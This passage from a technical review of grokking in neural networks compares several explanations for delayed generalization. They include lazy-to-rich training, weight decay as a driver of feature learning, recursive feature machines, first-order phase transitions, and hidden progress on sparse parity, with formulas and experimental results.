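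Kumar and colleagues present the rising norm as evidence against the efficiency argument of Varma and colleagues. The rise does show that the norm need not fall, but the efficiency argument is about whether a general solution or a memorizing one needs a smaller norm to produce equally large logits. The network at initialization is neither solution, so the later growth of its norm does not show which one is more efficient.

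Weight decay still has a role in the lazy-to-rich explanation, because it keeps changing the kernel, which prevents a network from staying lazy. Kumar and colleagues cite a proof that the kernel changes at a rate proportional to the strength of weight decay, λ. This fits the finding by Liu and colleagues that the grokking delay is proportional to 1/λ.

### The evidence from transformers

Kumar and colleagues also varied α in the one-layer transformer of Nanda and colleagues, which uses cross-entropy and AdamW. The delay almost vanished at α = 0.15. Separately, raising the weight decay λ from 1 to 5 removed the delay at α = 0.5, and raising α to 1.4 brought it back, which suggests that weight decay and laziness compete directly.

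The learning rate complicates these results. Kumar and colleagues recommend setting it to η = η₀/α² when α changes, which keeps early training speed the same under gradient descent on squared error. Singh, Misra and Orvieto (2026), in *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias*, point out that this rule does not suit Adam. Multiplying the output by α multiplies the gradient by about α, but Adam's steps hardly depend on the size of the gradient, so the rule changes the step size unnecessarily. It also changes the effect of weight decay, which AdamW multiplies by the learning rate. At α = 0.15, both the learning rate and the decay per step would be about 44 times as large as at α = 1. If the delay is proportional to 1/(ηλ), as in the weight-decay formulas, these increases alone could explain why the delay almost vanished.

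Singh and colleagues tested this on the same kind of transformer. Larger values of α slowed generalization when the learning rate followed the η₀/α² rule, as Kumar and colleagues had found, but sped it up when the learning rate was fixed at 0.001. They attribute the reversal to the softmax, where a larger α makes the probabilities more extreme, as a lower temperature would.

The fixed-rate experiment isn't a clean test of laziness either. When Adam's steps are the same size, a network with a larger α changes its outputs more at every step, which can speed up all of training. The reversal does show that α isn't a simple measure of laziness under Adam, so the transformer results are much weaker evidence than those from plain gradient descent.

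These transformers also seem to be rarely lazy. Singh and colleagues used only training examples to track the effective rank of the features just before the logits, and found that it changed continuously during training. Kumar and colleagues report that their transformer departed from its linear approximation early in training but grokked much later. They therefore describe the move from lazy to rich training as a sufficient but not necessary cause of late feature learning.

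The lazy-to-rich explanation has a harder problem with deep networks trained with cross-entropy, many of which never generalize without regularization. Cross-entropy keeps pushing their logits up, so the weights should eventually move too far for the linear approximation to hold. The explanation doesn't account for these networks' failure to reach the rich regime. Softmax collapse could be one reason, though not for the deeper networks that Prieto and colleagues trained on squared error.

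### Features can change before test performance does

*Delays in generalization match delayed changes in representational geometry* (2024) reports that, on image classification, the NTK moved away from its initial state well before test performance improved, which suggests that leaving the lazy regime and generalizing are separate events. The timing of generalization matched a later change in the geometry of the network's internal representations.

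The direction of the kernel's change may matter more than its size. In *Feature Learning Dynamics under Grokking in a Sparse Parity Task*, Sanguino Baustiste, Bachmann and colleagues tracked the kernel's leading eigenfunctions, the patterns that a network with that kernel learns fastest. During overfitting, these patterns did not generalize. Later they aligned with the few input bits that determine the answer.

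Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, found something similar in a small network trained on half the table of addition modulo 97. They averaged the kernel over examples with the same answers to see how it related the 97 possible answers to one another. A wave pattern in this averaged kernel grew steadily stronger between 3,000 and 20,000 updates, and training accuracy was already at its maximum for much of that time. The waves are the same kind of structure as the clock arithmetic that Nanda and colleagues found.

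These measurements support the claim that useful features form late. They also suggest dividing the delay into the time until the features begin to change and the time from then until they are good enough for the network to answer test examples correctly.

### How long feature learning takes

Kumar and colleagues did not derive how long a network stays lazy. Several later theories give partial answers.

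Bordelon, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotic Dynamics for Delayed Feature Learning in a Toy Model*, return to the polynomial task and solve its training dynamics in the limit of many inputs and many examples. With γ = D/P, where P is the number of training examples, the gap between test and training loss at time t is approximately

$$\text{test loss} - \text{training loss} \approx \frac{2\alpha\gamma}{N}\sum_{i,j}\int_0^t R_{ij}(t,s)\,C_{ij}(t,s)\,ds$$

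Here R measures how much a small push to the weights at time s still affects them at time t, and C measures how similar the error signals are at the two times. The gap arises because training reuses the same examples, so their past influence on the weights adds up. It vanishes with unlimited data and tends to grow with α.

Bordelon and colleagues compared the theory with networks that had 3,500 inputs, two hidden units, and 15 to 30 times as many examples as inputs. The theory predicted well how the hidden units lined up with β. But R and C must be computed numerically, so the formula doesn't give the delay directly. It also assumes that γ is small, whereas grokking is strongest when data is scarce.

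For a small α, they do derive a time. Both losses begin to fall at

$$t \approx \frac{2}{3\rho}\ln\frac{1}{\alpha A_0}$$

where A₀ is the initial alignment of the hidden units with β. Lowering α removes the gap between training and test loss, but it also makes both fall later.

Nam and colleagues explain this kind of slow start by feedback between layers. In a linear network where a feature's strength is the product ab, the gradient on a is proportional to b, and the other way round. If a and b start equal and small, and the inputs have variance 1, the product approaches its target S along an S-shaped curve:

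$$\frac{a(t)\,b(t)}{S} = \frac{1}{1+\left(\dfrac{S}{a(0)\,b(0)}-1\right)e^{-2St}}$$

With S = 1, a product that starts at 0.01 gets halfway to S after 2.3 units of time, and one that starts at 0.0001 takes 4.6. A single-layer model that starts at zero gets halfway after 0.7.

Gning and Dohmatob describe recent work by Nishiyama and Imaizumi (2026) as an exact theory of grokking for linear regression with diagonal networks, whose features are products of this kind. In that theory, as in Gning and Dohmatob's own model, the time to generalize grows roughly as the logarithm of one over the feature's starting strength.

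This is compatible with Kumar and colleagues' finding of longer delays with larger starting weights, because the two results concern different weights. Large weights overall make it easy to fit the training data without learning new features, while a useful feature that starts weak is slow to grow. A slow feature alone would delay training and test performance equally, so grokking also needs a faster way to fit the training data. Either the initial kernel or a set of uninformative inputs can provide it.

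How lazy a network is also depends on how its weights are spread over the layers, so we can't infer it from the total weight norm. In the linear network, a² − b² stays constant during training, so if one layer starts much heavier than the other, nearly all the change happens in the lighter one. In a nonlinear network, changing only the first layer can alter the features, while changing only the last layer leaves them fixed. Nam and colleagues cite an experiment by Kunin and colleagues (2024) in which starting a transformer with heavier later layers shortened its grokking delay on modular arithmetic.

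### Weight decay as the cause of feature learning

Pracher and colleagues derive a time for networks trained on squared error with weight decay. Their theory begins with the error that weight decay leaves after the early fit. In a homogeneous network with κ layers and a fixed kernel, the fraction of the labels left unfitted along eigenvector j settles at

$$\frac{\kappa\lambda}{\Lambda_j+\kappa\lambda}$$

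with λ scaled to match the way the loss is averaged. With two layers and λ = 0.01, a pattern with eigenvalue 1 keeps 2% of its error, while one with eigenvalue 0.01 keeps 67%. Weight decay therefore leaves the most error in the patterns that the current features represent worst.

This error then changes the features. Pracher and colleagues follow the kernel's strength Λ along one pattern that the task needs. In a two-layer network, after the early fit,

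$$\frac{d\Lambda}{dt} = 2\lambda\left(\frac{a\,y}{\Lambda+2\lambda}-\Lambda\right)$$

where y is the size of that pattern in the labels and a is how strongly the leftover error builds up the kernel. The factor λ in front means that feature learning takes a number of steps proportional to 1/(ηλ). Growth stops at

$$\Lambda^* = -\lambda+\sqrt{\lambda^2+ay}$$

This limit falls as λ rises, so weight decay that is too strong can keep the feature below the strength needed to generalize.

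To test the theory, Pracher and colleagues trained 7,560 small networks on addition modulo 23, each with a different combination of learning rate η and weight decay λ. Among the networks that grokked, the time at which test accuracy first reached 10% was proportional to 1/(ηλ). A grid of 1,890 transformers showed the same scaling for the time to reach 80% accuracy, even though transformers are not homogeneous.

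The scaling is well supported, but it doesn't show that feature learning causes the delay. Linear models with fixed features, such as the one Kim solved, give the same 1/(ηλ) scaling, as Pracher and colleagues acknowledge. Their derivation also assumes that a is positive and roughly constant, and they fitted the boundaries between runs that grok and runs that don't to the results instead of computing them from measured kernels. The wave patterns that formed after the networks fit the training data are more direct evidence for feature learning.

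The theory also does not cover the networks that first motivated the lazy-to-rich explanation, which Kumar and colleagues trained without weight decay. When λ = 0, weight decay leaves no error to drive the slow growth, so the growth stops. In these networks, the error that changes the features must come from training data that the initial features have not yet finished fitting.

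## Feature learning as a phase transition and without gradient descent

A neural network can change its features only while some training error is left to produce a gradient, so it is hard to tell whether late generalization comes from better features or from something else that happens as the loss falls. Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024) separated the two in *Emergence in non-neural models*, using a method that groks without gradient descent even though it fits its training data perfectly from the first round.

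### Recursive feature machines

The method, a recursive feature machine, repeats kernel regression. Between rounds it updates a matrix M that sets how much each part of the input counts toward the similarity between examples. M starts as the identity matrix, so every part counts equally. Each round has two steps:

1. Fit the training data exactly. The prediction is f(x) = Σⱼ αⱼ k(x, xⱼ), where k is the kernel, and solving a set of linear equations gives the coefficients αⱼ. One of the two kernels that Mallinar and colleagues used is k(x, x′) = (xᵀMx′)².
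2. Measure how strongly f responds to each direction in the input, and build the new M from the result.

The second step uses the average gradient outer product (AGOP):

$$G = \frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n} J_j J_j^\top, \qquad M \leftarrow G^{1/2}$$

where J_j lists the derivative of every output with respect to every input at training example j. If there are two inputs and f(x) = 3x₁, then G has a 9 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere, so the new M has a 3 there. In the next round, x₂ no longer affects the similarity between examples.

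Mallinar and colleagues ran 30 rounds on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division modulo 61. Training loss was zero in every round. For the first eight rounds, test accuracy stayed near zero and test loss did not change, even when measured only on the output for the correct answer. Test accuracy then rose steeply to 100%.

The final M shows why the method succeeds. At the start, the kernel has the same weakness as a wide network's initial kernel: two pairs of numbers count as similar only if they share a number, whatever their sums. By the end, M has the form

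$$M = \begin{pmatrix} A & C^\top \\ C & A\end{pmatrix}$$

where C is circulant, which means that each row is the row above shifted one place to the right. An entry of C therefore depends only on the column number minus the row number, and c(j − i) can stand for the entry in row i and column j. A adds a constant, plus a bonus for shared numbers. For two pairs (a, b) and (a′, b′) with no shared numbers, the kernel becomes

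$$k = \big(\text{constant} + c(a-b') + c(a'-b)\big)^2$$

If the pairs have the same sum, then a − b′ = a′ − b and the two terms are equal. For (3, 5) and (4, 4), both are c(−1). For (3, 5) and (7, 9), they are c(−6) and c(2). Squaring gives a larger result on average when the terms are equal, so pairs with the same sum are more similar on average, by twice the variance of the entries of C. The same structure appears for multiplication and division once the numbers are reordered by their discrete logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition.

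Almost any circulant matrix works. When Mallinar and colleagues filled C with random numbers, a single round of ordinary kernel regression did better than the full algorithm. They also prove that, with the whole table as training data and a separate matrix for each answer, circulant features make kernel regression carry out the Fourier arithmetic that Nanda and colleagues found in networks. The proof does not explain why the algorithm finds these features.

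### What carries over to networks

Neither the training loss nor the weight norm can explain the delay in this method, because the loss is zero throughout and there are no network weights to shrink. Kernel regression does pick the function with the smallest kernel norm among those that fit the data exactly, but it does this in every round, including the eight that fail to generalize. The method generalizes only when M changes which functions have a small norm.

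Mallinar and colleagues conclude that a general explanation of grokking cannot depend on the size of the weights, the efficiency of circuits or the optimizer. That follows only if all grokking has the same cause. In one of their experiments, a network trained by stochastic gradient descent on 40% of the addition table did not generalize fully without regularization, but did with either weight decay or a penalty on the trace of the AGOP, the total sensitivity of the outputs to the inputs. This suggests that weight decay helps by changing the features, but the network still needed some form of regularization to generalize fully.

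Other network experiments support the feature-learning explanation more directly. Networks with one hidden layer also developed circulant features, and the products of their first-layer weights (W₁ᵀW₁) correlated at 0.92 to 0.96 with the square root of the AGOP. Transforming the inputs with a random circulant matrix, which gives the network suitable features from the start, nearly removed the delay. Trained on 17.5% of the table, networks with transformed inputs reached 100% test accuracy within several hundred epochs, while networks with ordinary inputs had not reached it after 3,000.

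The evidence against a separate lazy stage is weaker. In the kernel method, the features improved steadily from the first round. In the networks, the AGOP also moved toward its final form from early on, but for addition and subtraction the circulant pattern began to improve only after a delay.

A delay of eight rounds counts as grokking under Amir's definition, which doesn't specify a mechanism. But each round fits the training data completely rather than taking a small step. In a gradient-trained network, the remaining error limits how fast the features can change, whereas the AGOP update works even when there is no error. The kernel method therefore shows that test performance can stay flat while features improve, which is one part of grokking, but it can't explain why a network takes 10,000 steps instead of 1,000.

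Later work also finds limits to the comparison between recursive feature machines and neural networks. *The Features at Convergence Theorem* (2025) replaces the AGOP with a different rule for updating features and gets the same late generalization, though with different circulant matrices, so the AGOP is not the only possible mechanism. *K-Inverse-RFM* (2026) reports that recursive feature machines match networks on clean arithmetic data but perform much worse than networks when the training data are corrupted, unless the algorithm is modified.

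### A jump between equilibrium states

Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, leave out the course of training altogether. They calculate where a network's weights end up if training continues indefinitely with weight decay and random noise:

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = -\nabla\Big(L(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2\Big) + \text{noise}$$

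Here L is the squared-error loss. The weights never settle at one point, but the distribution of weights across many runs eventually stops changing. At this equilibrium, the probability of a set of weights is

$$p(\theta) \propto \exp\left[-\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\Big(L(\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2\Big)\right]$$

where σ² is the strength of the noise. Without data, each weight would have a variance of σ²/λ, so weight decay and noise together set the typical size of the weights.

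In their first task, the target depends on a single direction w* among D inputs:

$$y = z + b\,(z^3 - 3z), \qquad z = w^*\!\cdot x$$

The linear part is easy to learn and the cubic part is hard. For each hidden unit, with weights w, Rubin and colleagues track the overlap Φ = w · w*. When D is large, the probability of a given Φ has the form e^(−D·S(Φ)). With D = 150, a value of Φ where S is higher by 0.1 is about three million times less likely, so nearly all hidden units have values of Φ close to the lowest minima of S.

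Before the jump, S has one minimum, at Φ = 0. The hidden units vary somewhat more along w* than along other directions, but none has specialized in it. At the jump, two new minima near Φ = 1 and Φ = −1 become as deep as the old one, and some units move there. This reduces the remaining error, which makes moving less advantageous, so the two groups coexist, like droplets in a vapor. With still more data or less noise, only the new minima matter. Physicists call this kind of transition first-order because the new state is already distinct from the old one when it appears.

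The jump occurs when the quantity

$$u = \frac{n^2\sigma_a^2}{\sigma^4 D N}$$

reaches a critical value, which is about 30.2 for b = −0.3. Here n is the number of training examples, N is the number of hidden units, and σ_a² sets the size of the output weights. Doubling the data has the same effect on u as halving σ², while widening the network lowers u. For n = 3,000, D = 150, N = 700 and σ_a² = 8/700, the formula puts the jump at σ² = 0.18, and that is where trained networks began to learn the cubic part. An infinitely wide network would need about 500,000 examples for this.

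Feature learning makes the hidden weights larger in this model. In the experiments, a unit at Φ = 0 had a squared norm of about 0.5, and moving to Φ = ±1 adds about 1 to it. Units still make this move under weight decay because it reduces the error. This is another case where useful features do not require smaller weights, although it does not compare a memorizing network with one that generalizes.

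The theory has two gaps as an explanation of grokking. First, it replaces sums over the training examples with averages over all possible inputs, which removes the difference between training and test error. For modular addition, it uses the entire table, so there are no unseen pairs, and it adds an unusual sixth-power penalty on the weights to simplify the calculation. Second, the error falls by about 30% across the range of noise where old and new minima coexist, which is far from a jump to perfect accuracy.

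The other gap is that an equilibrium calculation gives the final state for each amount of data, noise or width, but not how long a network takes to reach it. The minima suggest one possible reason for a delay, since a hidden unit has to pass through very unlikely values of Φ to get from one to another, but Rubin and colleagues do not calculate how long this takes. They checked the connection by training 50 networks at each of three widths on 600 examples for 7 million epochs. At the narrowest width, where the new minima were clearest, the test loss stayed flat for a long time and then dropped sharply.

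It is also unclear how general the first-order jump is. *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (2026) applies standard tests from physics to modular addition, treating the modulus as the size of the system. The results favor a real transition over a smooth change but do not establish whether it is first-order. In Mallinar and colleagues' kernel method, test accuracy rose fairly sharply once the training set passed about 25% of the table, but test loss fell gradually as they added data.

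### Weight decay as the source of the gradient

Tian (2025), in *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking*, returns to gradient descent and asks what the hidden layer of a two-layer network learns from. In the first stage, the output layer fits the training data using the hidden layer's random features. Once it has done so, the gradient G that reaches the hidden layer is approximately

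$$G \approx \frac{\lambda}{(c_1N+\lambda)(c_2n+\lambda)}\;YY^\top F$$

where F holds the activation of each hidden unit on each training example, Y holds the labels (both with their averages subtracted), N is the number of hidden units, n is the number of examples, and c₁ and c₂ are constants. Before subtracting the averages, an entry of YYᵀ is 1 if two examples have the same answer and 0 otherwise. The gradient therefore pushes each unit to respond alike to all the pairs with the same answer.

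In the second stage, the units learn independently. Each one climbs an energy function of its own weights w:

$$E(w) = \tfrac12\big\lVert Y^\top\phi(Xw)\big\rVert^2$$

where X holds the inputs and φ is the activation function. The energy is high when a unit's total activation differs strongly between answers. For modular addition with an odd modulus and φ(x) = x², Tian proves that every peak of this function is a wave with a single frequency, the building block of clock arithmetic. In the third stage, the units interact. Units with similar features push each other apart, and once the network has learned some frequencies, the gradient favors the missing ones.

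These peaks survive in a random part of the table if the number of examples is at least on the order of p log p, where p is the modulus. The whole table has p² entries, so the share needed shrinks in proportion to (log p)/p. Raising the modulus from 23 to 127 should cut that share by a factor of about 3.6. The theorem shows only that this much data is enough, but in Tian's experiments the boundary between memorizing and generalizing followed the same curve.

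With too little data, the peaks can shift to features that only memorize. Near the boundary, both kinds can exist, and the learning rate can determine which kind training finds. On 20% of the table for modulus 127, Adam found general features at learning rates of 0.001 and 0.002 but memorizing ones at 0.005.

Tian's analysis offers another explanation for ungrokking, the loss of generalization after further training on fewer examples. Removing data changes the peaks of the energy function, and λ does not appear in that function, so the critical amount of data should not depend on λ. Varma and colleagues derived the same result from circuit efficiency. Because both explanations predict it, their ungrokking experiments are weaker evidence for efficiency than they first seemed, although Tian does not derive how a trained network would move from one peak to the other.

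Weight decay has two roles in Tian's argument. It keeps the hidden weights from growing without limit as they climb the energy function. More importantly, it prevents the output layer from fitting the labels perfectly, and the leftover error supplies the gradient for new features. Neither role involves clearing away memorized answers. When the weight decay coefficient λ is small, this gradient is proportional to λ, so weight decay acts as the learning rate for features. In Tian's runs on 40% of the table for modulus 71, networks grokked with λ = 0.0002 and did not with λ = 0. Pracher and colleagues also rely on this kind of leftover error.

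Tian calls weight decay sufficient but not necessary, because a useful gradient also exists early in training, before the output layer has finished fitting. If the output weights start small, this gradient contains the same term YYᵀF with little noise. Slower fitting makes the gradient last longer, which is how Tian explains grokking without weight decay under plain gradient descent or with StableMax. Starting the output layer at exactly zero sped up feature learning, by up to ten times in deeper networks. But this also lowers the starting weight norm, so the weight-norm explanation could account for some of the speedup.

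Tian predicts that a moderately larger output scale speeds up grokking and cites Kumar and colleagues in support, but they found that under plain gradient descent it lengthens the delay before generalization. The conflict probably arises because Tian calculates how strong the early gradient is but not how long it lasts, and a network with a larger output scale also fits its training data sooner.

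Tian does not derive the time between stages, so the theory describes how the delay depends on λ but not how many steps it lasts. The gradient shrinks as the network's width N grows, so a very wide network should learn features slowly or not at all. This agrees with Rubin and colleagues' result that widening a network can prevent the jump.

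## Hidden progress during the plateau

Theories of late feature learning assume that something useful happens inside a network while its loss and accuracy stay flat. But the curves would look much the same if the network were wandering at random among solutions that fit the training data and had not yet found one that generalizes. Researchers can tell the two apart by checking how much the delay before generalization varies between runs, whether more noise shortens it, and whether a network with a head start generalizes sooner.

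### A random walk among solutions

Beren Millidge proposed the random version in a blog post, *Grokking Grokking* (2022), which he labeled mostly speculative. In his account, when a network has barely enough weights, the weight settings that give zero training loss form separate regions, and training gets stuck in whichever one it reaches first. With many more weights, these regions merge into one connected surface. Training first reaches a more or less random point on this surface, where the network probably generalizes badly. The gradient is then zero on average, but stochastic gradient descent estimates it from small batches, and the noise in these estimates keeps the weights moving. After a long random walk, they reach a region that generalizes. Weight decay shortens the walk if the good solutions lie near zero, because it leaves a smaller region to explore.

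Networks that have grokked rarely lose the ability to generalize, even though a random walk could leave a region that generalizes as easily as it enters one. Millidge's *Addendum to Grokking Grokking* (2023) suggests two reasons. Gradient noise tends to push the weights toward flatter parts of the surface, and flat parts take up far more of the volume. Both reasons assume that flatter solutions generalize better. Kozyrev's *How to explain grokking* (2024) also models grokking as Brownian motion and applies ideas from thermodynamics.

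Batch noise can't be the general cause of grokking. Nanda and colleagues trained their addition network on the whole training set at every step, so there was no batch noise, and the network still grokked. Batch noise also fades when every training example has almost zero loss, because each example's gradient is then close to zero.

A more recent theory keeps the noise but gives it a smaller role. Luo, Gagné and colleagues (2026), in *A Stochastic-Geometric Theory of Scaling Laws in Grokking*, describe training with Adam and a penalty on the squared weights as a random process. They picture the starting weights on a thin outer shell, the memorizing solutions on a smaller shell inside it, and the general solutions in a core. On products of permutations of five objects, the average weight norm was 248 at the start, 186 when the network had fitted its data, and 70 when it generalized. They derive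 an average delay of

$$T \approx \frac{\bar s}{\eta\lambda}\ln\frac{\rho_M}{\rho_G} + \frac{c_1}{b\lambda} + \frac{c_2}{\lambda^2}$$

where ρ_M and ρ_G are the norms at memorization and generalization, b is the batch size, s̄ is the average scale by which Adam divides gradients, and c₁ and c₂ are constants that depend on the task. The main term is the same steady shrinkage as in the weight-decay formulas. Noise changes the speed of the shrinkage through s̄ and adds corrections, but it doesn't have to carry the network to a solution by luck.

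Luo and colleagues' measurements are also evidence against a blind search, because the delay varied little between runs. If a network had the same small chance of finding a general solution at every step, the delay would follow a geometric distribution, whose standard deviation is about as large as its mean. For a random walk along a line from a wall to a target, the standard deviation would be 82% of the mean. Over ten runs on the permutation task, the delay averaged 12,471 steps with a standard deviation of 1,072, or 9%. On addition modulo 127, it averaged 7,145 steps with a standard deviation of 4%.

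### A task with no partial credit

The most detailed case against random search comes from Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*. They trained networks on sparse parity. Each input x is a random string of n values, each +1 or −1, and the label y is the product of k of them:

$$y = \prod_{i\in S} x_i$$

The network has to learn which k positions make up the set S. With n = 50 and k = 3, there are 19,600 possible sets. A wrong set gives the right label on about half of all examples, so 20 random examples are usually enough to rule out every set but S.

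Finding S is much harder than recognizing it, because a nearly right guess does no better than a completely wrong one. If the label is x₁x₂x₃ and a learner guesses x₁x₂x₄, its predictions agree with the label exactly half the time, so its accuracy gives no sign that two of the three positions are right. For algorithms that learn only from noisy averages over the data, which in practice include gradient descent, the work needed grows at least in proportion to n^k, which is about as bad as trying every set.

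An algorithm that uses individual examples can avoid this by treating the labels as a system of equations and solving it. That method fails with even a little label noise, but Barak and colleagues' networks still learned when 49% of the labels were flipped, so they were not using it.

Barak and colleagues tried 15 network configurations, from single neurons to ordinary networks with 1,000 hidden units, with n up to 30 and k up to 4. With the best learning rate, every configuration solved the task within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of trials, and most succeeded much more often. In most configurations, the error stayed near 50% for a long time and then fell quickly.

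### The Fourier gap

Barak and colleagues explain this success by a small signal in the gradient that identifies the relevant positions from the start. Their simplest example is a single neuron with all its weights equal to 1. It outputs the sum of the inputs if the sum is positive and zero otherwise. Training minimizes the correlation loss, −y·f(x), where f(x) is the neuron's output. The gradient on weight i, averaged over all inputs, is

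$$g_i = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\,y\,x_i\,\mathbf 1[\textstyle\sum_j x_j > 0]\,\big]$$

where the last factor is 1 when the neuron is active and 0 otherwise.

If position i is relevant (in S), multiplying y by x_i cancels the x_i already in the product, because x_i² = 1, and leaves a product of k − 1 inputs. If position i is irrelevant, the result is a product of k + 1 inputs. The gradient therefore measures how strongly the majority vote of all the inputs correlates with a product of k − 1 or k + 1 of them. The correlation is stronger for the smaller product, and this difference is the Fourier gap.

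With five inputs and y = x₁x₂, the gradient is −0.1875 on each of the two relevant weights and +0.0625 on the other three, so a step of gradient descent raises the relevant weights and lowers the others. With more inputs, n in total and k of them relevant, the gradient on a relevant weight is (n − k)/(k − 1) times as large in magnitude as on an irrelevant one, or about 16 times for n = 51 and k = 4. The relevant inputs can already be identified from the gradient of one such neuron, even though that neuron can't compute the parity by itself.

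This example works only when k is even. When k is odd, k − 1 and k + 1 are even, and the majority vote has no correlation with a product of an even number of inputs. The neurons then need bias terms to break the symmetry.

The signal is weak compared with the noise in a small batch. The gap shrinks in proportion to n^(−(k−1)/2), so detecting it takes on the order of n^(k−1) examples. With a batch of about n^k examples, the right positions stand out after one step. With small batches, the signal has to build up. If a relevant weight drifts by β per step and the noise has a standard deviation of σ per step, then after t steps

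$$\text{drift} \approx \beta t, \qquad \text{noise} \approx \sigma\sqrt t$$

and the drift overtakes the noise once t exceeds (σ/β)². This sketch assumes that the gradient stays close to its starting value. In tests with one neuron that used a sine function, the gap grew during training, so the real process may speed itself up.

Barak and colleagues prove that a two-layer network can learn parity this way, but only for even k, starting weights of +1 or −1, and very large batches. In their experiments, networks also learned parity with other starting weights and with batches of a single example. For those cases, the Fourier gap is a well-supported but unproven explanation.

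### Why blind search does not fit

Training time grew roughly as a power of n, with an exponent proportional to k, so tasks with fewer relevant inputs were much faster to learn. A search through random weights would not speed up in this way, since a random network's chance of being close to the solution shrinks exponentially with n. The scaling doesn't rule out a random search through sets of k positions, which would also take about n^k steps.

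The distribution of training times suggests that the network makes progress during the plateau rather than searching at random. A random search is more likely to finish on its first step than on any other, so some runs should succeed almost immediately. Barak and colleagues saw no successes near the start in a million trials. Training time also depended mostly on the initial weights. Runs with the same initial weights but different random data took about equally long, which would be unlikely if each run were a random search.

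For larger n, the scaling curves bent upward, meaning the exponent increased. Exhaustive search would keep the same exponent at every n. Barak and colleagues suspect that the weights drift during training, which changes the gradient and weakens the original signal.

If each hidden unit searched independently, a network with 1,000 times as many units should finish training about 1,000 times sooner. Barak and colleagues tried networks with up to 3 million units and found that training time stopped improving well below that size. Extra units mainly prevented unusually slow runs.

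They also looked for a simple progress measure and chose the largest change in any weight since the start:

$$\rho_t = \max_i\,\lvert w_i(t) - w_i(0)\rvert$$

In the sketch above, ρ_t grows in proportion to t if there is a consistent signal and only to √t if there is none. In their runs, ρ_t rose during the plateau, clearly faster than in a network trained on pure noise. The loss began to fall only when the relevant weights had grown larger than all the irrelevant ones.

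Barez and colleagues note that researchers usually derive progress measures from the finished mechanism, but this measure doesn't require knowing the mechanism. Still, a measure that rises before the loss falls is not necessarily evidence about the mechanism. Barak and colleagues point out that even a search through a fixed list of guesses has a progress measure, namely how far down the list it has got.

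Such measures don't always give much warning either. *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) adapts several of them to the task of deciding whether two numbers are both even or both odd. Restricted loss began to fall only about 50 epochs before test loss, and the movement of the weights levelled off early in training. Either progress on this task is less gradual or these measures fail to detect it.

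### A plateau that can be solved exactly

One of Barak and colleagues' models shows how continuous growth can leave accuracy flat for most of training. They split the inputs into k groups, with one relevant input in each, and use a network that multiplies k weighted sums, one for each group. They call it a disjoint-PolyNet. When training uses the exact average gradient of the correlation loss, the irrelevant weights never move. Each relevant weight grows at a rate equal to the product of the other relevant weights. If all weights start at 1, the relevant ones stay equal, and with k = 3 each of them follows

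$$\frac{dw}{dt} = w^2 \quad\Rightarrow\quad w(t) = \frac{1}{1-t}$$

The weight becomes infinite at t = 1. It takes 90% of that time to reach 10 and 99% to reach 100.

Accuracy depends on the size of w relative to the sum of the irrelevant inputs in its group. If each group has 10,000 irrelevant inputs, their sum has a standard deviation of 100, so the relevant input has little effect until w is of a similar size. Barak and colleagues' formula for the error gives the following accuracies.

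| Share of the time to t = 1 | Relevant weight | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 50.0% |
| 90% | 10 | 50.0% |
| 97% | 33 | 50.9% |
| 99% | 100 | 66% |
| 99.5% | 200 | 93% |
| 99.67% | 300 | 99.6% |

They prove a general version for k of 3 or more. The share of training time during which the error stays above 49% is at least

$$1 - O\big((n/k)^{\,1-k/2}\big)$$

so it approaches 100% as the groups get larger. For k = 3, the remaining share shrinks as one over the square root of the group size.

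The weights in this model change smoothly. The quantity 1/w falls at a constant rate throughout training, so someone who knew to track it could predict the jump in accuracy from the first few measurements. The jump looks sudden partly because the growth of w accelerates and partly because of the accuracy threshold.

In this example, the average correlation loss is −w³, which falls from −1 to −1,000 during the first 90% of the time. But the loss on a single data point typically has a size of about a million, so sampling noise would hide the change in a small batch. The irrelevant inputs keep the progress from showing up in accuracy.

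Some networks have no plateau on this task. When Barak and colleagues used wide networks whose units raise their input to the power k, the error fell steadily from the start, especially with large batches. The same kind of learning can therefore be hidden or visible, depending on the network.

### From fresh data to a fixed training set

These results explain a plateau but not grokking as a whole, because the main experiments and all the proofs use new random examples at every step. A network that never sees an example twice can't memorize its training data, so training and test error stay high and then fall together.

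The argument about signal and noise changes when the training set is fixed. Sampling errors in fresh data differ from step to step and average out, but a fixed set repeats the same errors on every pass, so they build up along with the signal. The network can memorize these errors, and the proofs don't carry over to this case.

Barak and colleagues saw grokking on fixed training sets, using a network with 100 hidden units. With an intermediate number of examples, the network memorized first and generalized much later. With more examples, training and test error fell together, and with too few the network never generalized. But these experiments used weight decay. Stronger weight decay let networks generalize from fewer examples, but when it was too strong, they couldn't fit the data at all. *Egalitarian Gradient Descent* (2025) also reports a long plateau on sparse parity in training with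 weight decay. These experiments therefore can't show that hidden progress leads to grokking on its own, though Prieto and colleagues' StableMax networks did grok on sparse parity without regularization.

In *A Tale of Two Circuits*, Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023) studied networks that grokked on sparse parity (n = 40, k = 3). They trained the networks, which had 1,000 hidden neurons, on 1,000 examples with weight decay. To find out how many neurons mattered, they removed those with the smallest incoming weights until the predictions changed. Before grokking, the predictions depended on a large part of the network. Afterward, six neurons were enough in three of the five runs and eight in the other two.

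The neurons in this small subnetwork had about the same average norm as the others for most of the plateau. Shortly before test accuracy jumped, their norms grew rapidly while the norms of most other neurons decayed. The total weight norm would hide this because it combines the growing and shrinking norms. Merrill and colleagues describe the process as a competition between a dense subnetwork that generalizes badly and a sparse one that takes over.

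These results are modest evidence of hidden progress. The number of active neurons fell at the same time as the test loss, and the norms changed only slightly earlier. Merrill and colleagues also used some weight decay in every run, so weight decay may be why the sparse subnetwork became dominant. They note that eight neurons can compute the parity of three bits by checking each of the 2³ combinations, and that six are enough with a cleverer design. But they did not verify that the trained networks use either method, and training never found a four-neuron design that also works.

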